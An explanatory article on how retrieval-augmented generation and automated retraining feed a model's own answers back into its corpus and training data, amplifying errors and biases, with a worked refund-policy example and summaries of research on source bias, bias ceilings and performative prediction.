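# Feedback loops in retrieval-augmented generation and automated retraining: how models amplify their own errors and biases

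## How an AI system comes to learn from its own answers

In an AI feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. A chatbot writes an answer, a person or a program stores it, and the same chatbot later finds it in a search or trains on it. Companies often build such loops on purpose because past answers cost little to collect, are plentiful, and are often good. But the chatbot also gets its wrong answers back, in a form that looks like evidence.

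### Where a system keeps what it knows

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats (Druck and Smith, 2026, *RAG Collapse*). The same question can therefore get different answers. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, and the weights don't change until someone trains the model again.

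Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second store of knowledge outside the weights. In RAG a model first searches a collection of documents and then answers with the retrieved passages in its prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to write. The collection is the corpus. The retriever is the component that scores documents against a query and returns the highest-ranked ones. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to Meta AI in 2020 and describe it as a pairing of memory learnt in training with evidence fetched on demand. Rathee, V and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Corpus Feedback*, put it in one line:

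$$a = G(q, d_1, \ldots, d_k)$$

The generator *G*, a language model, produces the answer *a* from the query *q* and the *k* documents that the retriever ranked highest. Older retrievers such as BM25 match exact terms, while dense retrievers turn queries and documents into vectors and compare their meaning. The formula has no term for who wrote the documents.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually of the job it has to do, and changes the model's weights. Companies repeat it on a schedule because products and policies change. At Airbnb, updating the customer-support models this way used to take three months, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut the cycle to weeks in *Agent-in-the-Loop*.

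An AI system's answers can return to it through the corpus or through the model's weights. Write-back means storing a system's output where the same system can later retrieve it. A retraining loop repeatedly updates a model on data that earlier versions of it produced or influenced. Both cause contamination, which means that a corpus or training set contains data the model produced or influenced. Correct answers count as contamination just as false ones do. Text is self-authored when the model that retrieves it or trains on it also wrote it.

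### The routes back

The broadest route is the public web, which chatbots with a search tool draw on for answers and developers use for training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in their AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. These figures include text from all models, so the share from any one model is smaller.

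The sources that chatbots cite may contain more AI-generated text. Druck and Smith collected the references that ChatGPT gave for about a thousand questions, and a detector classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated or mixed in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Both work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm, and most of their questions ask for comparisons of products, brands or places, the topics marketers are most eager to publish on. For the more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%. The 42.7% figure is fair for shopping-style queries but probably too high for ChatGPT as a whole.

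Chatbot answers sometimes go online unedited. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, reported that Google had indexed conversations for which users had pressed a "share" button. Almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations had been indexed earlier, and Fortune (2025) counted more than 370,000 from xAI's chatbot Grok. For a chatbot to draw on these pages when it answers, its search must also retrieve them. This has happened with AI-generated text, at least between companies. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which OpenAI's model cited the online encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI.

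Inside a company, an AI system's answers take a shorter route back to it. Microsoft's *Update knowledge base using customer knowledge management agent* describes a tool that drafts a help article when a support worker closes a case, using the notes, emails and conversations attached to it. Companies can also have the tool publish the article to staff, customers and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft scheduled general availability for October 31, 2025. Zendesk sells a similar product that drafts articles from the last 90 days of solved tickets. If an AI assistant wrote the replies in those tickets, the articles are based on the assistant's own text.

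Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, tested write-back on four sets of questions. Storing every answer raised coverage, the share of questions for which the retriever found something close, from 20% to 71%, but citation accuracy fell from 58% to 17%. The whole gain in coverage came from the model's own answers, since they were the only documents added. When Chinthala stored only answers that passed automatic checks, the corpus grew by 140 documents instead of 500, coverage was 41%, and citation accuracy was 33%. The experiment did not measure how many of the stored answers were false.

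AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep a memory of past runs and retrieve from it when a similar task comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of filling that memory. An agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records got 16.9% right with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13.0% when it stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only runs that matched the known right answer. The three methods ranked the same for a driving agent, but storing every run barely changed the performance of an agent that classifies network attacks. A deployed agent has no answer key, so 38.9% is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy to expect in use.

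Memory can also hold rules that the agent has inferred from its runs. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe what they call error reproduction, in which a wrong rule shapes a run and the agent then infers the same rule again from the record of that run. Deleting the original rule does not remove the runs it shaped. Their direct evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this mechanism but does not prove it.

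Fine-tuning on logged answers changes a model's weights. In the Airbnb pilot, 40 support workers saw two model-written replies per case, marked the better one, noted whether they had used it, and flagged missing knowledge. Their annotations on more than 5,000 cases were used for retraining. The system also retrieves from historical cases, so past conversations can influence it through both retrieval and fine-tuning. Even so, its score for response correctness rose from 0.851 to 0.882. People were correcting the data throughout, and an automatic filter discarded 34.5% of the examples before they reached the model that writes the replies.

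A system's answers can also affect its training by two routes that carry no text. First, its decisions can change the outcomes that later serve as its training labels, as when a ticket counts as "resolved" because the assistant closed it. Second, users' ratings of its answers can be used to improve it. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes NVInfo AI, an internal assistant at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which records thumbs up and thumbs down and uses them to improve its component models. A thumbs up shows that a user liked the answer, but users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to judge whether it is true.

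### A refund period of 30 days

An invented example combines these routes. A company sells headphones online and gives refunds within 14 days of delivery. Its support assistant is a RAG system that retrieves from the company's policies and help articles. A tool turns closed tickets into new help articles, and every month the company fine-tunes the model on resolved tickets. One day the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days.

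The error first goes round through the corpus. Each step ends with what could have stopped it there.

1. The customer asks how long she has to return her headphones for a refund. The retriever misses the refund policy and returns a passage about exchanges, for which the company allows 30 days, and the model answers "30 days". A better retriever would have prevented this, as would a check of the answer against the policy before it went out.
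2. The customer has no reason to doubt the answer. She says thank you, and the ticket closes as resolved. An employee who read the ticket before it closed might have noticed.
3. The tool finds no article that gives a 30-day refund period, concludes that one is missing, and drafts it. A comparison that looks for gaps can let a false statement through because it is new. Here a person can step in: Microsoft lets companies hold new articles as "Pending" until a reviewer approves them, and GitLab describes Zendesk drafts that carry an "AI-generated" label and wait for an editor. Automatic publishing removes the pause.
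4. A second customer asks the same thing. The new article resembles the question more closely than the policy does, and it may also profit from source bias, a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text of similar content. The model answers "30 days" again, this time with a company document to cite. A retriever that gave official policies priority, or left self-authored articles out, would have broken the loop.

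The other circuit runs through the weights.

5. At the end of the month the company gathers its resolved tickets as examples of good answers, and the refund tickets are among them. A filter could drop them, provided it compares them with the policy and not with the help article.
6. Fine-tuning makes "30 days" more probable whenever somebody asks about refunds, even if the retriever returns nothing useful. Before release, the company could run the new model on a reference test set, a list of questions with answers checked by people and kept out of both the corpus and the training data. One question about refunds would be enough.
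7. The updated model answers new customers, and their tickets enter next month's training data. The last chance lies outside the system: a customer asks for her money on day 20, the accounts department refuses, and she complains. If the accounts department consults the help article and pays, even that signal disappears, and the company's own records now support the wrong rule.

Each loop can bring back an error that was removed from the other. If an editor finds the false article and deletes it, the fine-tuned model still gives 30 days, and when the next ticket closes, the tool drafts the article again. If the company instead retrains the model on clean tickets but leaves the article online, the system can retrieve the article and repeat the error. The company has to correct both the articles and the training data, and it can do so only if it has kept provenance, the record of who or what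 produced each piece of data, when, and from which sources.

### Errors, attacks and loops

The wrong answer in step 1 is an ordinary mistake. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of the many kinds of errors RAG systems make. If nobody had stored the answer, it would have misled one customer without changing the chance of misleading the next. Self-reinforcement begins when the stored answer makes the same answer more likely later. This can happen without ill will or further mistakes, with every component in the refund case working as designed from step 2 onwards.

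Poisoning is different because somebody chooses the false content and plants it where the system will find it. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested retrieval against polished, search-optimised AI pages and, separately, against pages written to do harm. With the harmful pages, BM25 exposed about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers built on language models suppressed more of it. That defence may do little for the headphone company, because its help article is fluent, relevant and written in good faith, so it doesn't look like an attack. An attacker can start a loop by planting one page for the system to copy, but most of what follows can happen without an attacker.

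The harm also takes different forms. In the refund case, the system loses accuracy by moving away from the right answer. Answers can also lose diversity without any of them becoming false. Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, and got ten different lists. They then expanded one of the model's answers into an article, replaced one of the original sources with it, and repeated the procedure. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One streamer who had initially appeared in half the lists was now in all of them, and another who had initially appeared often was in none. Different names survived in each of nine separate runs, which suggests that the outcome depended largely on chance. The counterpart in training is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare cases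 and later decline in quality.

A loop can also bias a system against a group of people. Suppose the headphone company's assistant passes fewer complaints to a human when the customer writes in broken English. Those tickets close sooner and count as resolved, so the next model learns from them to do the same. If few customers write this way, the assistant's average accuracy hardly changes, and a company that tracks only the average won't notice the problem.

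## When a loop amplifies an error and when it limits it

A bias like the one against customers who write in broken English does not necessarily grow forever. How far it grows depends mostly on how much the model distorts the data it learns from and how much of each new batch comes from people. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) combined these factors in a theorem that puts an upper bound on the bias's growth.

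### How far a bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto's loop starts with a dataset that people have labelled. Each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model to all the earlier examples, then trains a new model on the whole collection. Their example is photo tagging, where some users write their own tags, others accept the model's suggestions, and the developer later gathers both from the web.

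"Bias" in the theorem can be any average over labelled examples, such as the share of complaints sent to a human. It is measured relative to the average in the human-labelled data, so the theorem is about departures from human practice, whether or not that practice was fair. Calibration error, δ, is the gap between the bias of a model's outputs and the bias of its training data. If 20% of the complaints in the training data were sent to a human and the model sends 19.5% of similar ones, δ is 0.5 percentage points. A model with a small δ can still be unfair or wrong, but it adds little to the bias already in its data.

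Now suppose the training data have moved away from the human average by an amount *b*. The *m* new human examples have a bias of 0. The *k* new model-labelled examples have a bias of at most *b* + δ, because the model reproduces what it learned and adds up to δ. The bias of the whole dataset stops growing when the new batch is exactly as biased as the old data:

$$\frac{m\cdot 0 + k\,(b+\delta)}{m+k} = b \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

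The model trained on these data adds its own δ once more, which gives the ceiling:

$$\text{model bias} \;\le\; \frac{k}{m}\,\delta + \delta \;=\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

A ceiling exists because the model's push is the same size every round, while the pull of the human examples gets stronger the further the data have moved. For δ = 0.5 percentage points the formulas give these limits:

| New examples per round (human : model) | Limit for the training data | Limit for the model | Dataset growth needed to get halfway |
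|---|---|---|---|
| 500 : 500 | 0.5 points | 1 point | 4 times |
| 200 : 800 | 2 points | 2.5 points | 32 times |
| 100 : 900 | 4.5 points | 5 points | about 1,000 times |
| 0 : 1,000 | none | none | – |

Without new human examples, nothing counteracts the bias, and in the worst case it rises by a further 1.15 points each time the dataset grows tenfold. The original human examples don't prevent this because they become a smaller share of the dataset with each round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) contains a related proof that, without fresh human data, no later model can do better than the first, even if the dataset keeps every original example.

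The limits assume that the model errs by the full δ in the same direction every round. Taori and Hashimoto tested how pessimistic this assumption is with an image classifier. They started with 50,000 pictures, half of them dogs, and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Both increases were well below the limits because δ shrank as the dataset grew. When they trained each model on only 50,000 pictures, so that δ could not shrink in this way, the bias grew more and came closer to the limits. In the main runs, accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points even as the bias grew.

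### Why the change is hard to see

An accumulating dataset approaches its limit slowly because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. For example, a dataset might start with 10,000 human examples and gain 100 human and 900 model-labelled examples a month. With δ at 0.5 points, the training data can move by at most 0.04 points in the first month, 0.33 points in the first year and 0.9 points in the first seven and a half years, compared with an eventual limit of 4.5 points. A monthly test on 1,000 answers has a sampling error of about 1.5 points for a share near two thirds, so no single test would show these changes.

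Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derived the speed for a model that copies its data exactly. If every round adds the same amounts, an error in the first model fades in proportion to

$$t^{-m/(m+k)}$$

where *t* is the number of rounds and the exponent is the human share of the new data. The approach to Taori and Hashimoto's limit follows the same power law, which is where the last column of the table comes from. It also means that recovery is slow. If the original dataset contained an error and only a tenth of the new data is human, the dataset has to grow about a thousandfold before the error halves. And if the human share itself keeps falling fast enough, for instance by half every round, part of the error never goes away.

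### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest answer

The size of δ depends a good deal on how the model labels ambiguous inputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset of photos of women in health care, in which nurses and doctors look the same and there are two nurses for every doctor. A classifier that always picks the likelier label tags every woman as a nurse, so the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 100% and δ is 33 percentage points. If half of the new labels come from this classifier, the training data drift towards 83% nurses. A model that instead picks labels at random in the proportions it learned tags 67% of the women as nurses, so the share in the training data stays the same.

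Always choosing "nurse" is right for 67% of the pictures, whereas choosing labels at random in proportion to their frequency is right for 56%. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that amplifies the bias.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found the same effect with real labels. Fifty people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The researchers then varied the noise in the labels while keeping the three-point bias toward "sad". The network reproduced that bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but called every array sad when the labels were random and the faces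 no longer helped to predict them.

Language models often fail to preserve proportions, even though they pick their tokens at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the 70/30 split correctly. They traced part of the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the open model OLMo-2, the gap between the requested and actual proportions grew at every stage of that training, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a scale from 0 to 1.

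Changing how the model picks its tokens helps only a little, because the probabilities themselves are wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that the best such change they tried removed 19% of the error. Training worked better. They rewarded a small model for answers it gave too rarely and penalised it for those it gave too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%. Both experiments used proportions stated in the prompt, so they don't directly measure δ, which concerns proportions in the training data. But they make it risky to assume that δ is small for a deployed assistant.

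### Drift with and without a direction

The preference for "nurse" causes systematic drift, meaning that it pushes the data in the same direction every round and would do so again if the loop were restarted. Data can also drift by chance alone.

Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and make a new die whose probabilities match the results, so that a face that came up three times now has a probability of 30%. You then roll the new die ten times, reweight it the same way, and keep repeating the process. No face has an advantage, and before the first roll, the expected probability of each face in any later round is one sixth. But a given face has a 16% chance of not appearing in the first ten rolls, and there is a 73% chance that at least one of the six is missing. A missing face has a probability of zero on the next die, so it can't come back. After about 20 rounds there is usually only one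 face left, and a second attempt may well end with a different one.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) analyzed this process mathematically in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. With *N* rolls per round, the average change in a face's probability *p* is zero and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For a fair die, a round of 10 rolls typically changes a face's probability by 12 percentage points, and a round of 1,000 rolls by 1.2. The number of rounds until the first face disappears grows in proportion to *N*. They also retrained a small neural network on its own predictions, with 30 possible states and 100,000 samples per round. The first state disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of disappearance times over 100 runs closely matched their formula.

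Larger samples therefore slow random drift but not systematic drift. If the person who copies the die records a tenth of the fours as sixes, fours become rarer whether there are ten rolls or a million.

Trained models show both kinds at once. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that real networks behave like the die plus a bias of measurable direction and size. Its sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the die does but also preserved false variants.

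A push in a particular direction can also be useful. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) presents a mathematical model of text that successive generators learn from and add to. In the model, unfiltered reuse gradually removes rare forms, while filters that reward correctness, quality or novelty can preserve richer structure. At the headphone company, checking each answer against the refund policy would be such a filter.

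Repeating a loop from the same starting point shows which kind of drift is occurring. The lists of Twitch streamers ended differently in each run, whereas the refund error would probably settle on 30 days nearly every time, because the retriever confuses refunds with exchanges systematically. The theorem is less reassuring than it seems, because its ceiling applies to the average over all possible runs and a company normally goes through only one. If one run ends 20 points above the human average and another ends 20 points below it, they average out to no bias. Taori and Hashimoto saw a mild case of this when they repeated the dog experiment with a weaker imbalance. The expected bias was so small that chance variation pushed the measured bias above the ceiling.

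### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution, that new human labels are as clean as the original ones, and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does.

It is reasonable to assume stable inputs for photo tagging, since a tagging model hardly changes what people photograph. That assumption fails with write-back, because a stored answer changes the passages retrieved into the prompt even if customers keep asking the same questions. A δ measured on prompts that contain the refund policy is therefore weak evidence of its value on prompts that contain the assistant's own article. The ratio of human to model data is also no longer a reliable guide, because a retriever doesn't sample documents in proportion to how many there are of each kind. One self-authored article among a thousand human ones can rank first in every search about refunds. The initial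 data may also contain self-authored text. Druck and Smith could not tell which of the web references they began with were already self-authored.

Human labels become biased when users adapt to a biased model. In the next stage of their experiment, Glickman and Sharot had new participants judge the arrays of faces, see the biased network's answer, and decide whether to change their own. Before the interaction, participants called 49.9% of the arrays sad. During it, their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

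The derivation above can take this into account. If the people who supply the *m* labels absorb a share *c* of the model's bias, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-c}$$

With equal numbers of human and model labels and δ at 0.5 points, the ceiling rises from 1 point to 2 if people absorb half the bias. If they absorb all of it, there is no ceiling, however many people the company pays to label data. Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed roughly 40% of the bias on average and 75% by the end. They saw the network's answer on every trial, so people probably absorb less in everyday use, but they are unlikely to absorb none. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a fuller version of this loop, in which outputs change users' preferences, users keep the outputs they prefer, and those outputs train the next model.

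The assumption about δ held in the dog experiment, where more data made the classifier better calibrated. It is weaker for language models. When Taori and Hashimoto generated text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable sentence, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds and exceeded the ceiling. They had estimated δ from the first model, as any company would have to, but the theorem requires a δ that holds for every set of labels the loop might produce, which can't be determined from the first model alone. The stages of OLMo-2 suggest that changing the training method midway also changes δ.

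### When the model changes the world it predicts

Some predictions change the outcome they predict, whereas wrongly tagging a doctor as a nurse in a photo doesn't change the person's job. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes the default more likely. If the applicant does default, the label that enters the next training set is true. Adding more real-world data won't dilute the error, because that data includes outcomes the predictions helped cause.

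Their simplest case is a biased coin, which translates easily into loans with invented numbers. Without the bank's model, 60% of a risky group would default. Each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the real rate. The bank predicts 60%, and 62.5% default. It retrains, predicts 62.5%, and 63.1% default. The process settles at 63.3%, where prediction and outcome agree. In general, if μ is the original distance from 50% and ε the strength of the influence, the distance settles at

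$$\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{10}{1-0.25} \approx 13.3 \text{ points}$$

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest prediction error. In this example (with a safer group at 40% as the mirror image), the error is smallest if the bank predicts 70% for the risky group, of whom 65% would then default. Exaggerating the risk reduces the error because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Neither stability nor prediction error measures whether the applicants are better off.

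Retraining converges if the model's influence on its data is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for ε < γ/β, where ε now measures how strongly the data respond to any change in the model, γ how sharply the loss function curves, and β how fast its slope can change. With a stronger influence, the model can swing back and forth. For example, when a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers take other routes. After retraining on data from the empty road, the app predicts no jam, and drivers fill the road again.

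Hardt is more optimistic about strong influence. If outcomes contain even a small part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, suitably constrained retraining eventually ranks items by that part. According to Hardt, this is true even if clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality. But the result holds only if the influence is equally strong for all items. Under Hardt's formula for unequal influence, a video of quality 1 with a feedback strength of 0.8 settles at a score of 5, above a video of quality 2 with a strength of 0.2, which settles at 2.5. The same could happen to two groups of customers if one reacts more strongly to how the assistant treats it.

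Retraining can therefore reach a stable point without producing a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which it converges on the model with the largest prediction error. Predictions that match outcomes don't prove that a model is good either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match average outcomes in every group and still explain none of the variation between people. Once the bank predicts 63.3% and observes 63.3%, it cannot tell from its current figures that the rate would otherwise be 60%.

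The bank can work out the strength of the influence from its old models, if it has kept them. The prediction rose by 2.5 points at the first retraining and by 0.625 at the second. Hardt shows that in a simple linear case like this one, the ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.25, is the strength of the influence. The bank can then use that ratio to work back to 60%. The method fails if default rates were already changing for another reason, such as a recession.

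## Retrieval: how machine-written text displaces human text and fixes errors

In the refund example, the false help article could mislead a second customer only because it outranked the company's refund policy. A retriever scores documents by how well they fit the query, not by whether they are correct, and a model's answer to a question usually fits that question very well.

### How a retriever scores text

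BM25 is the best-known sparse (word-matching) retriever. It computes a value for every word *w* in the query and adds the values up:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_w}{f_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,L/\bar L\right)}$$

Here *N* is the number of documents in the corpus, *n<sub>w</sub>* the number that contain the word, *f<sub>w</sub>* how often it occurs in document *d*, and *L*/*L̄* the document's length relative to the average. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rises with each repetition of the word, but by less each time, and falls as the document gets longer.

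Suppose the headphone company has 1,000 documents, of which 20 contain "refund", 50 contain "return" and 200 contain "days". A customer asks how many days she has to return her headphones for a refund. The policy is three times as long as the average document, uses "refund" and "days" once each, and uses "send back" instead of "return". Its score from these three words is 2.9. The help article is of average length and uses each of the three words twice, so it scores 11.3. Its score would be the same if it gave 14 days instead of 30.

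A dense retriever's score is the product of two vectors, *h<sub>q</sub>* for the query and *h<sub>d</sub>* for the document:

$$s(q,d)=\langle h_q(q),\,h_d(d)\rangle$$

In training, developers adjust the two encoders so that a question's vector is close to those of passages people marked as relevant and far from those of other passages. Such a retriever can match "send back" with "return". But the help article covers only one question, while the policy also covers shipping costs, damaged goods and warranties, so the article's vector will probably still be closer to the question's. Replacing 30 with 14 in the article would barely change its vector.

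Whether a person or a model phrases the query also affects which documents rank highest. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, derive that word-matching retrievers give the highest scores on average to documents that use words in the same proportions as the queries do. They then had Llama 3 rewrite every document in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite every query. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written documents at the top) to 1 (only human ones), BM25 averaged 0.18 for queries written by people and 0.03 for GPT-4's versions, with three collections slightly below zero for GPT-4's versions. In many RAG systems, a model rephrases the user's question before the search, which removes most of the advantage that human documents had under BM25.

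### Source bias

Text written to answer a query has an obvious advantage in retrieval, so Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether machine-written text is favored even without that advantage. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without seeing any query, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and ran each collection's queries. On the abstracts, a dense retriever called ANCE ranked the relevant human text first for 15.3% of queries and its rewrite first for 24.7%. Three other dense retrievers also favored the rewrites, but BM25 favored the human text, ranking it first for 26.7% of queries and the rewrite first for 21.0%.

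Annotators who compared 100 pairs without knowing the source judged the two texts equally relevant in almost every pair, which suggests the rewrites weren't simply better. However, the annotators were the researchers themselves and their colleagues. Starting with BM25 doesn't solve the problem either, because many search systems pass the first results to a reranker, a slower model that reorders them. When Dai and colleagues gave BM25's top 100 results to the reranker monoT5, it ranked the human text first for 19.7% of queries and the machine text first for 39.7%.

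They suggested that these retrievers can represent machine-written text more easily because most of the retrievers are built on language models. One sign of this is that machine-written text scores low on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a causal account in which retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity.

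*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) instead traces the bias to the data used to train the retriever. Xion and Nejdl noticed that Dai and colleagues had tested only fully trained retrievers, so they compared one retriever, Contriever, before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Before fine-tuning, Contriever ranked the human Wikipedia passage first for 23.5% of queries and the machine version first for 19.6%. Afterwards, the figures were 25.9% and 32.5%. Perplexity did not explain the change. On the scientific abstracts, the version with the lower perplexity got the higher score only 42.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

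Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern more widely. Of 13 retrievers, the five trained on relevance labels ranked machine text higher on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Results for the other eight were mixed. They attribute the pattern to a shortcut in the labels. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and machine text is more fluent than human text, so a retriever that learns to reward fluency will rank machine text higher. Consistent with this, the step from human to machine text in the retrievers' vector space points in a similar direction to the step from irrelevant to relevant passages. However, perplexity, a measure of fluency, accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so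 if this explanation is right, the shortcut must consist mostly of other features.

Source bias is therefore common among widely used retrievers, but developers can train a neural retriever without it. They can also make the bias worse through their choice of training text. After Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned Contriever on human Wikipedia passages, the retriever ranked human text first for 41.7% of queries and machine text first for 14.6%. After fine-tuning on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it ranked human text first for 22.1% and machine text first for 36.7%. If the headphone company trains its retriever on a help centre full of the assistant's articles, the retriever may learn to favour the assistant's style.

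### Ten rounds of write-back

All these experiments measure one search. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, ran the first detailed simulation of what happens when the answers go back into the corpus. They took the name from a theory in communication research, according to which people who think their opinion is in the minority stop voicing it. Their procedure has seven steps:

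1. Measure how well a RAG system answers questions from a corpus of human text.
2. Have five language models write a short document on each question from memory, and add these to the corpus.
3. Retrieve the five best documents for each question, with or without a reranker.
4. Have each model write an answer of about 100 words with those five documents in its prompt.
5. Delete phrases that give away a machine author, such as "As an AI language model".
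6. Add the answers to the corpus.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 up to the tenth round.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and four open models on 200 questions from each of four standard sets of factual questions (NQ, WebQ, TriviaQA and PopQA), using ten combinations of retrievers and rerankers. The retrievers and models stayed the same throughout, so any change in the results came from the corpus.

In the first round, the corpus contained five machine-written documents per question, just enough to fill the top five search results. They made up 81% to 86% of those results with the dense retriever BGE, depending on the question set, and 20% to 58% with BM25. At first, these documents often improved retrieval. With BM25 on TriviaQA, the share of questions with the correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. But with BGE on NQ, where retrieval was already good, it fell from 77%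 to 73%.

Human documents fell in the rankings over the following rounds, and after ten rounds they made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four question sets. The experiment's design partly determined the speed of this decline, because each round added five machine documents per question, which could take at most five more of the 50 places. But by the end there were only about 50 machine documents per question, so nearly all of them must have ranked above nearly everything people had written. The top results also became more alike, with more phrases in common.

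Retrieval accuracy, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results, dropped by an average of 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA between the first round and the last. Answer accuracy stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues measured it by exact match, which counts an answer as right if it contains the correct name, date or phrase.

### How wrong answers become fixed

Retrieval can get much worse without affecting the answers because the losses are on questions the models were already getting wrong.

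In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the top five results contain the correct answer for 80. The model answers 60 of these correctly and gets the other 20 wrong because it misses the correct answer or relies on a different passage. It also gets the remaining 20 questions wrong, since their results don't contain the correct answer. Retrieval accuracy is therefore 80% and answer accuracy is 60%. The system then stores its answers. For the 60 questions it answered correctly, it adds correct documents, which changes neither figure. For the 20 it got wrong despite retrieving the correct answer, it adds wrong documents, and after a few rounds these push the correct document out of the top five. Retrieval accuracy falls to 60%, while answer accuracy stays at 60%.

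Chen and colleagues observed this separation. In the early rounds, the top five results for a question often mixed documents with and without the correct answer. By round ten, the results almost always contained the correct answer when the model answered correctly and almost never when it answered wrongly. Answers to many questions changed between right and wrong when the first answers entered the corpus, but in later rounds fewer than 1% of questions changed from one round to the next.

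By round ten, the system has lost the chance to correct itself because the correct passage no longer reaches the prompt. In round one, a different random draw or a more careful prompt might have led the model to use that passage. Unlike the face that disappears from the die, the human document is still in the corpus, unchanged, and a different ranking could bring it back.

A better model corrects some of the errors. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replaced the models over successive rounds, from one with half a billion parameters to a group that included GPT-3.5, and used BM25 for retrieval. Exact match rose from 29.5% to 33.7% on NQ and from 35.5% to 44.2% on WebQ. Human text still fell from 78% to 6% of the top five results on NQ, so the improvement probably came from what the newer models already knew. Such knowledge helps with questions about history or television, but it wouldn't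 help with the headphone company's refund period, which a model can know only by retrieving or training on the company's documents. Current models would also make fewer mistakes on these questions than the ones in the experiment, so fewer wrong answers would become entrenched.

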